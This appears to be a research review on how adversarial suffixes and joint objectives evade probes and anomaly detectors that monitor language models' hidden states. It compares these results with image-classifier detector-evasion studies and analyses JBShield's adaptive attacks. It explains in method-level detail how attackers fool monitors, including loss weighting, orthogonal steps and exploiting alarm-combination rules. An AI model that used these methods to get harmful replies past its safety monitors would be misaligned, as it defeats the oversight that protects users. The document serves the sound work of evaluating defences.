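$$\mathcal{L}(s) = L_{\text{behaviour}}(s) + \lambda\, L_{\text{detector}}(s)$$

The behaviour term is small when the model is likely to write the harmful reply. The detector term is the detector's score for the resulting hidden states, weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives an ordinary jailbreak, while a very large $\lambda$ might produce a suffix that looks benign because the model refuses the request. Each attack in the harmfulness experiments was optimized against a single detector.

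For each detector, Bailey and colleagues optimized one embedding suffix on part of the harmful dataset and tested it on held-out requests. These requests came from the same dataset and probably resembled the others in style. A separate classifier, StrongREJECT, graded whether the replies were harmful and useful. They set each detector's threshold separately to flag 1% of benign cases.

### How the probes do on ordinary jailbreaks

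Before attacking the probes, the researchers measured how well the probes caught jailbreaks not designed to evade them. They collected seven groups of jailbreaks and kept only those that worked on Llama. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Type of jailbreak | Logistic regression, prompt | MLP, prompt | Logistic regression, reply | MLP, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized token suffix | 92.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
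| Request rewritten by another model | 64.0% | 83.3% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Template evolved by a genetic algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many examples of harmful compliance in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversation over several turns | 76.3% | 87.3% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| Opening of the reply already supplied | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous, including rare languages | 58.8% | 66.3% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
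| Average | 84.5% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

Most of the advantage of reading the reply comes from three rows. When another model has rewritten a request, often as creative writing, the logistic-regression probe that reads the prompt misses more than a third of the successful attacks, while the version that reads the reply misses fewer than one in twenty. This makes sense because the disguise is in the request, and the reply still has to contain the harmful material. The same holds for the miscellaneous group, where a request in an uncommon language may look little like the probe's training data.

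The choice of classifier also matters. The quadratic probe averaged 91.5% on prompts and 95.9% on replies, while a prompt-based mean-difference probe trained on the same data averaged only 39.7%. The mean-difference probe caught every many-example attack but none of the evolved templates and almost none of the rewritten requests.

These figures support the view that ordinary jailbreaks do not reliably evade a decent probe, but they also show that some do so without being designed to. An attacker who never thought about monitoring would still get a fair share of attacks past the weaker probes, and an anomaly detector could help by catching them.

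### Results with a detector in the objective

Bailey and colleagues report that when an attack's objective included a probe's score, embedding suffixes could reduce that probe's recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of attempts still obtained harmful replies. This happened both to probes that read the prompt and to probes that read the reply. Attacks on the anomaly detectors also succeeded, so the model could produce harmful replies from activations that a detector fitted to its benign activations classified as normal.

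This result covers each detector separately, and as the previous section explained, the states that evade one may be far from those that evade another. The researchers then scored each finished suffix with the detectors it had not been optimized against.

| Suffix optimized against | Detector that then scored it | Did the evasion carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | MLP probe | Yes |
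| Probe reading the reply | Probe reading the prompt | Yes |
| Probe reading the prompt | Probe reading the reply | No |
| Either kind of probe | Anomaly detector | No |
| Anomaly detector | Probe reading the prompt | Yes |
| Anomaly detector | Probe reading the reply | Only a little |

In the fifth row, the attacker optimized against only one detector but evaded both. This undermines the case for pairing a Gaussian detector with a prompt-based probe, because a defender who runs both would expect an attacker to have to optimize against both at once.

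This is also weaker than what a determined attacker could attempt. The suffix in the fifth row was optimized against a single target, and any success against the probe was a by-product. An attacker who optimized against both scores should do at least as well if the optimization works, because the suffixes that already pass both detectors remain available.

How often would such an attack beat the whole system? If the two detectors overlap as little as possible in what they catch, the share of requests that either one flags is the sum of their recalls. So when a share $j$ of attempts obtain harmful output, and the probe and the anomaly detector flag shares $r_P$ and $r_A$ of the same attempts, the attack success rate against the pair is at least

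$$j - r_P - r_A.$$

If a hypothetical attack jailbreaks the model 90% of the time and each detector flags 5% of attempts, at least 80% of attempts must succeed undetected. This bound holds regardless of how much the detectors' catches overlap, so recall close to zero for both detectors on the same suffix is enough to show that the pair has failed.

Used together, the detectors would do slightly worse than their separate scores suggest, because an operator would have to make both less sensitive to keep the total false alarm rate at 1%.

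### Which pairs survive a single-target attack

The same table shows better results for a different pairing, the anomaly detector with a probe that reads the reply. The anomaly detector catches attacks that target only the probe, and the probe catches most attacks that target only the anomaly detector. An attacker facing this pair therefore needs to target both.

That supports pairing the detectors, but I would not rely on it much without a test of an attack optimized against both.

 

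Bailey and colleagues suggest that evasion might transfer more to reply-reading probes if the reply-reading anomaly detectors fitted the data better. A loose detector lets the attacker stop at a state that is only roughly normal, which a probe may still classify as harmful. A tighter detector forces the attacker closer to truly benign states, where the probe is more likely to fail too. The limited transfer may therefore be due more to a weak anomaly detector than to a strong probe.

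An outsider could guess at a Gaussian anomaly detector more easily than at a probe. The anomaly detector depends on the model's weights and a supply of benign text, both of which are public for an open model, while the probe depends on the developer's choice of labelled examples. Keeping the detectors secret would therefore probably protect the probe better, but evasion carries over only from the anomaly detector to the probe.

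### How much the transfer results can support

The transfer pattern is based on a small number of attacks, with only one embedding suffix per detector. Each suffix was tested on many requests. Adding requests measures that suffix's performance more precisely, but a second suffix optimized from a different starting point might transfer better or worse. This limitation matters most for the anomaly detectors, because there were only a few of them.

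Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker who controls a model's training can defeat both types of detector. In this setting, too, evasion of anomaly detectors carried over to probes that read the prompt, but much less to probes that read the reply. However, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers with this kind of control had limited success against a Mahalanobis detector that combined all layers. Even when the attackers optimized strongly for evasion, at most 16.5% of triggered inputs escaped for one type of backdoor and 4% for another. That detector had a false positive target of 10%, though, which is ten times what Bailey and colleagues allowed.

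The transfer tests used only embedding suffixes, which could bias the results in the defender's favour. Such a suffix may produce unusual hidden states unless the attack's objective discourages them, and the objective of an attack on a probe alone does not. The anomaly detector might therefore be detecting a side effect of using embeddings, and a suffix of real tokens might be harder for it to detect.

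The anomaly detectors were also simple. A Gaussian at each layer is a crude description of benign states, and the variational autoencoder is not much more sophisticated. Other models of benign states might not fail in the same way. The language model, which has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, is small by current standards. The paper also reports attacks on a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that reduced the recall of monitors for SQL code to nearly zero. Those monitors were supervised, so the experiments do not test transfer between probes and anomaly detectors on a second model.

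The study does show that, in at least one safety-trained model, some inputs lead to harmful replies through internal states that a Gaussian detector classifies as normal and a probe classifies as harmless. The general argument for pairing the two detectors implied that such inputs should be very hard to find, and even one example casts doubt on that.

### Suffixes made of real tokens

The attacks that a user could type were weaker. To create them, Bailey and colleagues used their gray-box attacker to optimize a separate suffix for each of 20 harmful requests. The suffixes evaded a wide range of monitors while still jailbreaking the model, but they jailbroke it less often than embedding suffixes did and did not fully evade monitors that read the reply.

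Twenty requests is a small sample. Each request changes the measured recall by five percentage points, and a detector that caught none of the 20 could still have a true recall of about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers acknowledge the problem and report bootstrapped confidence intervals, which they computed by repeatedly resampling their results. Bootstrapping cannot help when all 20 results are the same, because every resample is then identical and the interval has zero width.

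The weaker results may also reflect the limits of the search methods, not just the strength of the monitors. The first method Bailey and colleagues tried found no successful token suffixes, and a different method succeeded only after long runs. If they had stopped after the first, they could have reported that the monitors resisted typed attacks. They expect better search methods to improve on their results.

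The token suffixes did not have to read like natural language, so a filter for improbable text might have flagged them even where the hidden-state monitors did not. Bailey and colleagues also leave open how well an attacker could do without the monitor's numerical score.

### Models trained to resist attacks on their hidden states

If the problem is that Llama can represent harmful requests in many ways, a developer might try to train the model so that it can't. Two existing methods partly do this. Circuit Breakers training scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes harmful material, so that it cannot continue coherently. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave safely under perturbations to its hidden states. Bailey and colleagues took versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with each method, fitted new monitors, and attacked the monitored models.

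The first attacks had no detector term. A single embedding suffix jailbroke the Circuit Breakers model on 95% of test requests, a much higher rate than the model's developers had found for embedding attacks. More surprisingly, the suffix also evaded many of the monitors, often reducing their recall to 0%. The model trained with latent adversarial training behaved similarly.

Bailey and colleagues propose that Circuit Breakers training builds something like a harmfulness detector into the model, because the scrambling has to start when the model's states look harmful and stay off otherwise. To get a coherent harmful reply, an attacker has to find states that do not trigger this detector. Those states also look harmless to an external probe, so the defense in effect pushes attackers toward inputs that evade the probe. I find this explanation plausible.

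The same reasoning would apply to any two defences that rely on the same features, since an attacker who evades one has already done much of what is needed to evade the other.

The anomaly detector that reads the prompt, by contrast, did much better against these attacks on the Circuit Breakers model than on the ordinary model, probably because the training had made harmful states more unusual. Probes that read the reply also kept their recall on the Circuit Breakers model, but the suffix moved their scores much closer to the benign range. Recall at a fixed threshold doesn't reflect such a shift until the scores cross the threshold.

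On these two models, the anomaly detector caught attacks that many of the probes missed, as the argument for pairing them predicts. But when the attacker added a detector term to the objective, the attacks evaded every monitor that had done well, including the anomaly detectors. Jailbreak rates stayed above 75% on the Circuit Breakers model and above 60% on the other.

Bailey and colleagues also tried training a model to be easy to monitor. They kept a logistic-regression probe fixed, searched repeatedly for embedding suffixes that fooled it, and updated the model until the probe recognized those inputs again. Before this training, an attacker could reach a 95% jailbreak rate with zero probe recall in about ten minutes. Afterward, about ten hours of optimization on one GPU still reduced recall to zero, but the jailbreak rate was only 35%. They expect that a longer or better-tuned attack would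 do better. Even so, making the attack take sixty times longer helped the defender more than retraining the probe, which new attacks still fooled after 70 rounds. The experiment did not include an anomaly detector, so it is unclear whether such training would make it harder to evade a probe and an anomaly detector together.

### What changed in the ICLR version

The 2024 and ICLR abstracts both report that recall falls from 100% to 0% with a 90% jailbreak rate, but the ICLR abstract has milder conclusions. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues wrote that all the defences they tested were vulnerable and called the results a fundamental challenge to monitoring hidden states. In the ICLR abstract, they call the results "nuanced" and say that some probe designs are more robust than others. They also use the term "obfuscation tax" for the loss of output quality when a model has to write SQL code while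 evading monitors. They still conclude that the monitors are not robust to adversarial attack, and they present their suggestions as partial fixes.

This is mostly a change of emphasis. The 2024 text had already reported that probes reading the reply were harder to evade and that evading monitors on more layers made the SQL worse, and it had recommended that future monitors read the reply across many layers. The fall from 100% to 0% was measured with the strongest attacker on a fairly easy task, and the newer abstract makes this harder to miss.

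### Later tests of parts of the result

Attacks that include the score of a hidden-state detector can evade it on other models too. In a 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked HiddenDetect, which compares a model's hidden states with a pattern associated with refusal. The adapted attack obtained harmful output in 81% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, an older open chat model. Multiplying these rates by the share of attacks the detector missed gave 78% and 90%, so HiddenDetect caught about 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and almost none on Vicuna.

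Two other results also show that an attack can evade a supervised detector without fooling a detector of a different kind. Derya and Sunar report that an attack optimized to get past JBShield still triggered RTV, their own Mahalanobis-based detector, which summarizes several layers. The other result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a token suffix optimized against a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The suffix lowered the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false positive rate, and the model still followed the injected instructions. The recall of a separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

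Flagging an input whenever either detector flags it would have helped there. Together, the probe and the text classifier must catch at least the 60% that the classifier catches alone, and they could catch nearly everything if they rarely catch the same inputs. But the text classifier is not an anomaly detector. It doesn't read the model's hidden states, which may explain why the evasion didn't carry over to it, but it was also a much worse detector to begin with, missing more than a third of the plain injections.

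*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports the result that fits least well with the others. Its detector, FreqMask-KM, produces an anomaly score without labelled harmful examples. The researchers tested it with an existing suffix attack designed only to stop the model from refusing. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with Llama 3 8B and 94% with Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. In the tests by Bailey and colleagues, by contrast, suffixes got past an anomaly detector only when they targeted it directly.

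The detectors are different, so the two findings can both be right. The type of suffix may also matter. If embedding suffixes disturb hidden states more than ordinary tokens do, they were easier for the earlier study's anomaly detectors to catch than typed attacks would have been. In either case, a defender can't assume that an attacker who doesn't know about the anomaly detector will trigger it.

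The FreqMask-KM researchers do not claim that their method resists adaptive attacks. They point out that a detector can rank harmful inputs above benign ones very well on a fixed test set and still fail at its operating threshold, because an attacker only has to move each input's score below that threshold. They consider this a weakness of any defence that stays fixed while the attacker adapts to it, whatever the detector measures.

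## Image-classifier experiments on fooling a classifier and its detector together

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly kept failing, and by 2017 several groups were trying to detect the alterations instead. An attacker facing both a classifier and a detector needs a single image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

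Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the inner layers of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They expected the inputs that fool both networks to form a "(small) subset" of those that fool the classifier. The case for pairing a probe with an anomaly detector relies on much the same intuition. But an attacker searches with an optimizer rather than at random, and can reach even a tiny region if the gradients of the two scores lead there.

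Metzen and colleagues demonstrated this themselves. Their attack tries to maximize

$$(1-\sigma)\,L_{\text{classifier}} + \sigma\,L_{\text{detector}},$$

where each $L$ measures how wrong one network is and $\sigma$ sets how much the attack concentrates on the detector. The attack could change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255. For some values of $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy still fell below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing.

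They then retrained the detector on new joint attacks generated throughout training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ they tried. That is a real improvement, but guessing would score 50% on their even mix of original and altered images, and they tested the detector against the same attack they used in training.

### Ten detection methods and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows the detection method but lacks the trained detector, and one who has both. The third attacker could beat every method, so they judged methods mainly by distortion, which is how much the attacker had to change the image. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection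 of handwritten digits.

| Kind of method | Attacker unaware of the detector | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Second neural network (three methods) | Two caught about 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10 all three had false positive rates of 28% or more | Beat all three, with 10% to 34% more distortion |
| Principal components (three methods) | One worked on MNIST only, because the digits have blank borders; another caught 62% at 37% false positives | Needed no more distortion than against an ordinary convolutional network |
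| Comparison of distributions (two methods) | One failed even when it compared 100 images at once; the other, a density estimate, worked on MNIST only | Beat the density estimate on MNIST with 86% more distortion |
| Random changes to the network, or blurring (two methods) | Randomization caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10; blurring undid 80% of weak attacks | Beat randomization 98% of the time, with five times the distortion on CIFAR-10; blurring added nothing |

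The density estimate is the method most similar to an anomaly detector on hidden states. It measures how likely the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer are, given those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. The attack probably pushes the activations toward the middle of the wrong class, where there are many training images.

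On MNIST, where the density estimate did work, Carlini and Wagner evaded it by adding a penalty for low likelihood to the attack's loss. The penalty fell to zero once an image was as likely as the median training image, so they were aiming for an ordinary score rather than an extreme one. A lower threshold of the kind discussed earlier would not have stopped the attack.

Keeping the fitted detector secret did not help either. An attacker who fitted a separate density estimate to the 5% of the training data that the defender had left out succeeded with equal distortion. This suggests that an outsider can approximate an anomaly detector without seeing it.

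The randomization detector was the hardest to fool. It switches off random parts of the network on each run and flags images whose predictions vary. The first attack on the classifier and detector together failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to the detector's score. The score came from probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance it against the other terms in the attack's objective. They rewrote the objective to fool many random versions of the network at once, and the success rate against the same detector rose to 98%.

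### An either-flag ensemble

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest early test of the pairing. It combined three detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Two were learned classifiers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, and the third was the density estimate. An image passed if its highest detector score was below the threshold, so the attack worked to lower the highest of the three scores. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which is still invisible to a person.

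Images optimized against a learned detector also fooled the density estimate 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the detector. Images optimized against the density estimate fooled the learned detectors only 18% or 21% of the time. In the language-model tests, evasion transferred in the opposite direction, from the anomaly detector to prompt-based probes. The most likely reason for the difference is that the density estimate hardly worked on CIFAR-10, so almost any image could pass it. The direction of transfer therefore seems to depend on the particular detectors.

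The joint attack evaded all three detectors in the ensemble with a modest increase in distortion, even though transfer rates between them were low. An attack on the density estimate alone, for example, would usually have triggered a learned detector.

### Why adding a detector term can fail

The usual joint attack minimizes $L_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda L_{\text{detector}}$, a weighted sum like the one in the language-model attacks. Here $L_{\text{classifier}}$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack can fail even when there is an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

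An attacker can change an image only by a limited amount, typically a cap on how much each pixel may change. If $\lambda$ is too small, the optimizer keeps making the classifier more confident in the wrong label long after the label has flipped, and uses up changes that could have lowered the detector's score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste". If $\lambda$ is too large, the image looks benign because the classifier still labels it correctly. The paper also points out that the right $\lambda$ can change during the search, in which case no fixed value works throughout.

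The two goals may also conflict. When they do, a step that makes the wrong label more likely raises the detector's score, the next step lowers the score but restores the correct label, and the search makes no progress.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with both problems. The Honeypot defence plants a deliberate weakness in a classifier during training. Ordinary attacks tend to exploit this weakness, leaving a recognizable pattern in the hidden activations, and the detector flags images that show it. The defence's developers had reported an AUROC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks.

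Carlini started with the weighted sum and got the AUC down to 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing. The useful values of $\lambda$ lay within a factor of two. The developers had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

The improved attack works only on whichever goal the image does not yet meet. When it needs to change the label, it also removes the part of the step that would affect the detector's score. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and it caught no adversarial images at a 10% false positive rate. The exercise took two and a half hours and covered only the baseline version of the defence. The developers responded by adding randomness and monitoring more layers.

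Bryniarski and colleagues turned Carlini's attack into a general method and tested two versions. The selective version works on one unmet goal at a time. The orthogonal version also corrects each step so that, to a first approximation, it leaves the other goal's score unchanged. If the directions that best improve the two goals' scores are 120 degrees apart, ordinary steps partly cancel, but a corrected step keeps 87% of its length, though it shrinks to zero if the directions are exactly opposed.

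The experiments tested attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, including a randomized version of Honeypot. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the wrong label the attacker chose and also escaped detection, with each detector set to a 5% false-positive rate. The tight limit allows each pixel to change by up to 1% of the brightness range, and the usual limit by up to about 3%.

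| Detector | What it examines | Success reported by its developers | Orthogonal, tight limit | Selective, tight limit | Best result, usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Resemblance to the planted weakness | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Hidden activations, read by a trained classifier | At most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | At most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
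| Steganalysis | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | Not tested | 100% |

Bryniarski and colleagues summarize their results as 0% classifier accuracy with a detection AUC below 0.5, although the AUC for the steganalysis detector was almost exactly 0.5. They had to rebuild that detector in simplified form.

Dense Layer Analysis is essentially a nonlinear probe. Under the tight limit, the orthogonal attack succeeded against it less than half as often as the simpler selective attack, so an evaluator who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have thought the detector far stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly.

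Neither version helps the attacker if every change that advances one goal hurts the other. A defender therefore needs two checks that conflict in this way, as JBShield's two signals may, not just two checks that are hard to optimize together.

### Imitating a benign image from the inside

An attacker can sometimes fool the classifier and the detector without having to balance the two goals. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nearly all of which the developers had evaluated against adaptive attacks. Against several detectors, they chose a real image from another class and altered the attacked image until the classifier's internal features matched the real image's. The classifier then gives the wrong label, and any detector that uses those features receives ordinary values.

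One defence measured how much an image's class scores changed when the defender added noise, and its developers claimed a 71.4% detection rate. It detected only 17% of adversarial images whose class scores matched those of a benign image. A version that used ten sources of noise detected only 10%, because the checks shared one limit on false alarms, which made each less sensitive. After Tramèr and colleagues also made the match robust to noise, detection fell to zero. Feature matching succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 against a different defence, built on generative models.

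Another of the thirteen defenses relied on two checks that its developers believed an attacker could not satisfy together. One rejected images whose predictions changed under noise, which catches images close to the boundary between two labels. The other rejected images that were too far from that boundary. The developers' own adaptive attack combined four loss terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term had outweighed the others. They dropped the combined loss, produced an image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and moved it gradually back toward the original. Often the image passed both checks at some point along the way.

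Detectors trained against strong attacks did better. For one such design, the attack reduced robust accuracy (roughly the share of attacked images the system still handled correctly) from 55% to 37% at a 5% false-positive rate. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack could reduce it much further.

### A stochastic ensemble that seemed to hold

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, reported a more hopeful result for defenders on MNIST. They placed autoencoders between the layers of a small classifier and switched them on at random, so the attacker faced a changing network. Their detector compared the classifier's prediction with that of a second, differently trained network and flagged disagreements. They concluded that fewer than 7% of the images from their strongest joint attack fooled both the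 classifier and the detector.

Like the earlier bound for a pair of detectors, that figure is only the smallest share of images that could have beaten both the classifier and the detector. Adam and colleagues got it by subtracting the detector's accuracy on attacked images, 63.5%, from the share of images that fooled the classifier, about 70%. The detector missed 36.5% of the attacked images, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 36.5%. If the detector's accuracy covers only images that had fooled the classifier, the share is about 26%. The detector also flagged about 9% of unaltered digits.

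The attack was probably weak as well. Including the detector in the objective reduced the attack's success rate even against the undefended classifier, from 99% to 79%, which Adam and colleagues attributed to a weaker gradient signal. They used the form of objective that Carlini and Wagner first tried against randomization, where it also failed. Their detector also compares probabilities, as the randomization defense did. In a separate test without the detector, images made for the undefended classifier fooled the random ensemble only 14% of the time, but a direct attack on the ensemble succeeded 98.4% of the time. A weak attack explains most of the apparent robustness, though nobody seems to have repeated the full joint test with a stronger attack.

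The more lasting finding from this work is that attacks transfer much less often between classifiers with perpendicular gradients than between classifiers with parallel ones. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of each kind and found a median transfer rate of about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. They suggested that perpendicular gradients would make it hard to fool both models, since progress on one might have no effect on the other. But this is ideal for an attacker who can optimize against both, because progress on one doesn't undo progress on the other, and the orthogonal attack tries to create this condition. Two detectors that measure unrelated things should therefore show low transfer and still be fairly easy to beat together.

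### Image detection in 2025 and 2026

Evaluations now routinely include joint attacks. *USAD* (2026), for instance, tests a statistical detector with an attack that raises the classifier's error while lowering the detection statistic, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses detector-aware attacks for its final evaluation.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested image counterparts of the two detectors in this report's title: a logistic-regression probe on activations and a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations. Each attack targeted the classifier and one detector. Across three image datasets, at a false positive rate of about 5%, 98–100% of successful adversarial images evaded the probe and 97–100% evaded the Mahalanobis detector.

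The paper's own verifier is a second classifier trained on attacks against itself. It let through 51% to 57% of the kind of attack it had trained on, and two other attacks with the same per-pixel limit succeeded no more often. Without the adversarial training, 99.8% got through. But when the limit applied to the total change across the image instead of to each pixel, about 95% escaped on two of the three datasets. The benefit seems to come from the adversarial training, and it may not extend far beyond the kind of attack used in that training.

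Mahalanobis distance looked much better in an older study, *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023). An adaptive attack started from images that fooled the classifier but triggered the detector, and made only 25.7% of them undetectable. The two studies used different classifiers and versions of the detector, which may account for some of the gap. A weaker attack is the more likely explanation, because better attack objectives have often overturned such results.

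Some recent evidence favours pairing. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines two measures of inconsistency between layers into one detector and tests it with the orthogonal attack, aimed at whichever measures the defender is running. At 5% false positives, robust accuracy was 33.7% with both measures and about 17% with either one alone. Pairing therefore roughly doubled robust accuracy even against a joint attack, although the attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

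Researchers have not tested every combination of classifier and detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) leaves to future work attacks that fool both a trained classifier and a reconstruction-based detector at once.

### What carries over to language models

The joint objective has the same form for language models, where a joint attack may likewise fail because the detectors really conflict or because the weight in the objective was badly chosen. Low transfer between detectors is also weak evidence that a joint attack will fail. He and colleagues found low transfer from the density estimate, but their joint attack still succeeded. The same caution applies to pairing an anomaly detector with a probe that reads the reply, which looked promising because attacks on one rarely fooled the other.

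Feature matching transfers poorly from image classifiers to language models, which helps defenders. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a cat as a dog can give the cat picture the internal features of a real dog picture, which both produces the wrong label and looks typical to the detector. But a language model with the hidden states of a recipe request at every token will write a recipe. The attacker needs states that look benign to the detectors and still produce harmful text, and there is no benign example to copy. Imitating a benign state may be enough, however, against a monitor that reads only the last prompt token.

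The attacker's constraints differ too. Image attackers may change each pixel only slightly, but they can adjust it smoothly and follow the gradient. A token suffix can look as strange as the attacker likes, but the attacker can change it only by swapping whole tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and the gradient poorly predicts a swap's effect on either score. The orthogonal method relies on small steps to keep one score steady while improving the other, so it does not apply directly to tokens. It suits embedding suffixes much better, because they are continuous and usually have no tight limit on their size.

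Discrete inputs alone are unlikely to protect a detector. He et al. also attacked a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white, which removes the gradient. They still found an adversarial version of every MNIST image they tried, though with nearly three times the usual distortion. Choosing between black and white is far simpler than choosing a token, so this result shows only that an attacker can work around a missing gradient.

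The largest difference between attacking an image classifier and attacking a language model is the goal. An image attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, and the selective method uses that change as the signal to switch to attacking the detector. Success is harder to determine for a harmful reply. The model may begin with a compliant phrase and then refuse, or write useless instructions, and an objective that rewards only a compliant opening would count both as successes. The attacker also has to keep hundreds of tokens coherent, harmful and correct while keeping the detectors' scores low, a requirement with no counterpart in attacks on image classifiers.

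## Language-model attacks aimed at two signals at once

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have optimized an input against a harmfulness probe and an anomaly detector in a single objective, though one may exist. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) comes closest, but it trains a model's weights, rather than an input, until the model's hidden states evade both a probe and a Mahalanobis detector. The attacks on inputs target other pairs of signals: two supervised signals from one model, two text classifiers, or a probe and a text classifier. Their results can't show how often a joint attack would beat a probe and an anomaly detector, but they do show how much the outcome depends on the rule that combines the two alarms, and that a joint attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

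### JBShield's two signals

*JBShield* (2025) presents a jailbreak detector that reads hidden states at the last prompt token. Its developers wanted to separate jailbreaks from plainly worded harmful requests, which a safety-trained model usually refuses anyway, so they scored two properties:

$$s_t = \cos(h-\mu_b,\; v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h'-\mu_h,\; v_j)$$

The toxic signal $s_t$ measures whether the state $h$ departs from the benign mean $\mu_b$ in the direction $v_t$ that leads from benign to harmful requests. The jailbreak signal $s_j$ measures whether a state $h'$ from another layer departs from the harmful mean $\mu_h$ in the direction $v_j$ that leads from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks. JBShield uses a both-flag rule, raising an alarm only when both scores reach their thresholds.

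Both signals need labelled examples, so JBShield is closer to a pair of probes than to a probe and an anomaly detector. The developers calibrate the jailbreak signal separately for each attack method, so they need examples of every type of jailbreak. They report an average accuracy of 95% across nine methods and five models. They also tried three adaptive attacks, which succeeded at most 18% of the time on any model and never on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

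Derya and Sunar found no detailed description of the objective behind those adaptive attacks and no public implementation, so they built their own. They optimized one token suffix for each of 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An attempt succeeded if a separate judge model rated the reply harmful and JBShield did not flag the prompt.

Their first objective targeted only the model's tendency to refuse. It succeeded with just 6.1% of suffixes, because the toxic signal fired on 92.8% of them and the jailbreak signal on all of them. They then dropped refusal from the objective and lowered a weighted sum of the two detector scores:

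$$\alpha\, s_t + \beta\, s_j$$

(The formula in the paper has minus signs, which would reward raising both scores. This is presumably a mistake, since the text and results describe lowering them.) The final attack combined the toxic score with the refusal term. The percentages below are shares of the suffixes each search produced.

| What the attack tried to lower | Suffixes produced | Toxic signal fired | Jailbreak signal fired | Attack success rate |
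|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak signal only | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, jailbreak weighted double | 100 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Both equally, smaller weights | 99 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 13.1% |
| Both equally, larger weights | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14.2% |
| Both, toxic weighted double | 82 | 1.2% | 100% | 40.2% |
| Toxic signal only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Toxic signal and refusal (final attack) | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% |

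The attacker's success rate falls from 50% to about 14% when the attack also targets a second signal, but the table supports an explanation for the drop other than the added signal. The result is therefore less encouraging than it seems for anyone who wants to pair detectors.

The search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt. JBShield flagged a prompt only when both scores reached their thresholds, so lowering either one far enough ended the search. The jailbreak score is easier to lower, and took only a few steps when it was the sole target. But lowering it doesn't help the attacker, because the model refuses a harmful request that shows no sign of a jailbreak. All 100 suffixes in the top row evaded the detector, but none produced harmful output.

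In each equal-weight run, the toxic signal did not fire for 27 suffixes. If all the successes came from those, which seems likely given the top row, then 13 of the 27 worked in one run and 14 in the other. That is about half, the same as when the attack targeted the toxic signal alone. So the joint attack did worse because it usually found a way past the detector that didn't make the attack succeed, and stopped there. It never had to suppress both signals, so its low success rate is almost no evidence of how hard that would be.

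The final attack, which added the refusal term, succeeded with 47 of 88 suffixes (53.4%), compared with 47 of 94 (50%) without the term. The percentage rose only because there were fewer suffixes. Measured against the original 100 requests, the success rate was 47% in both cases.

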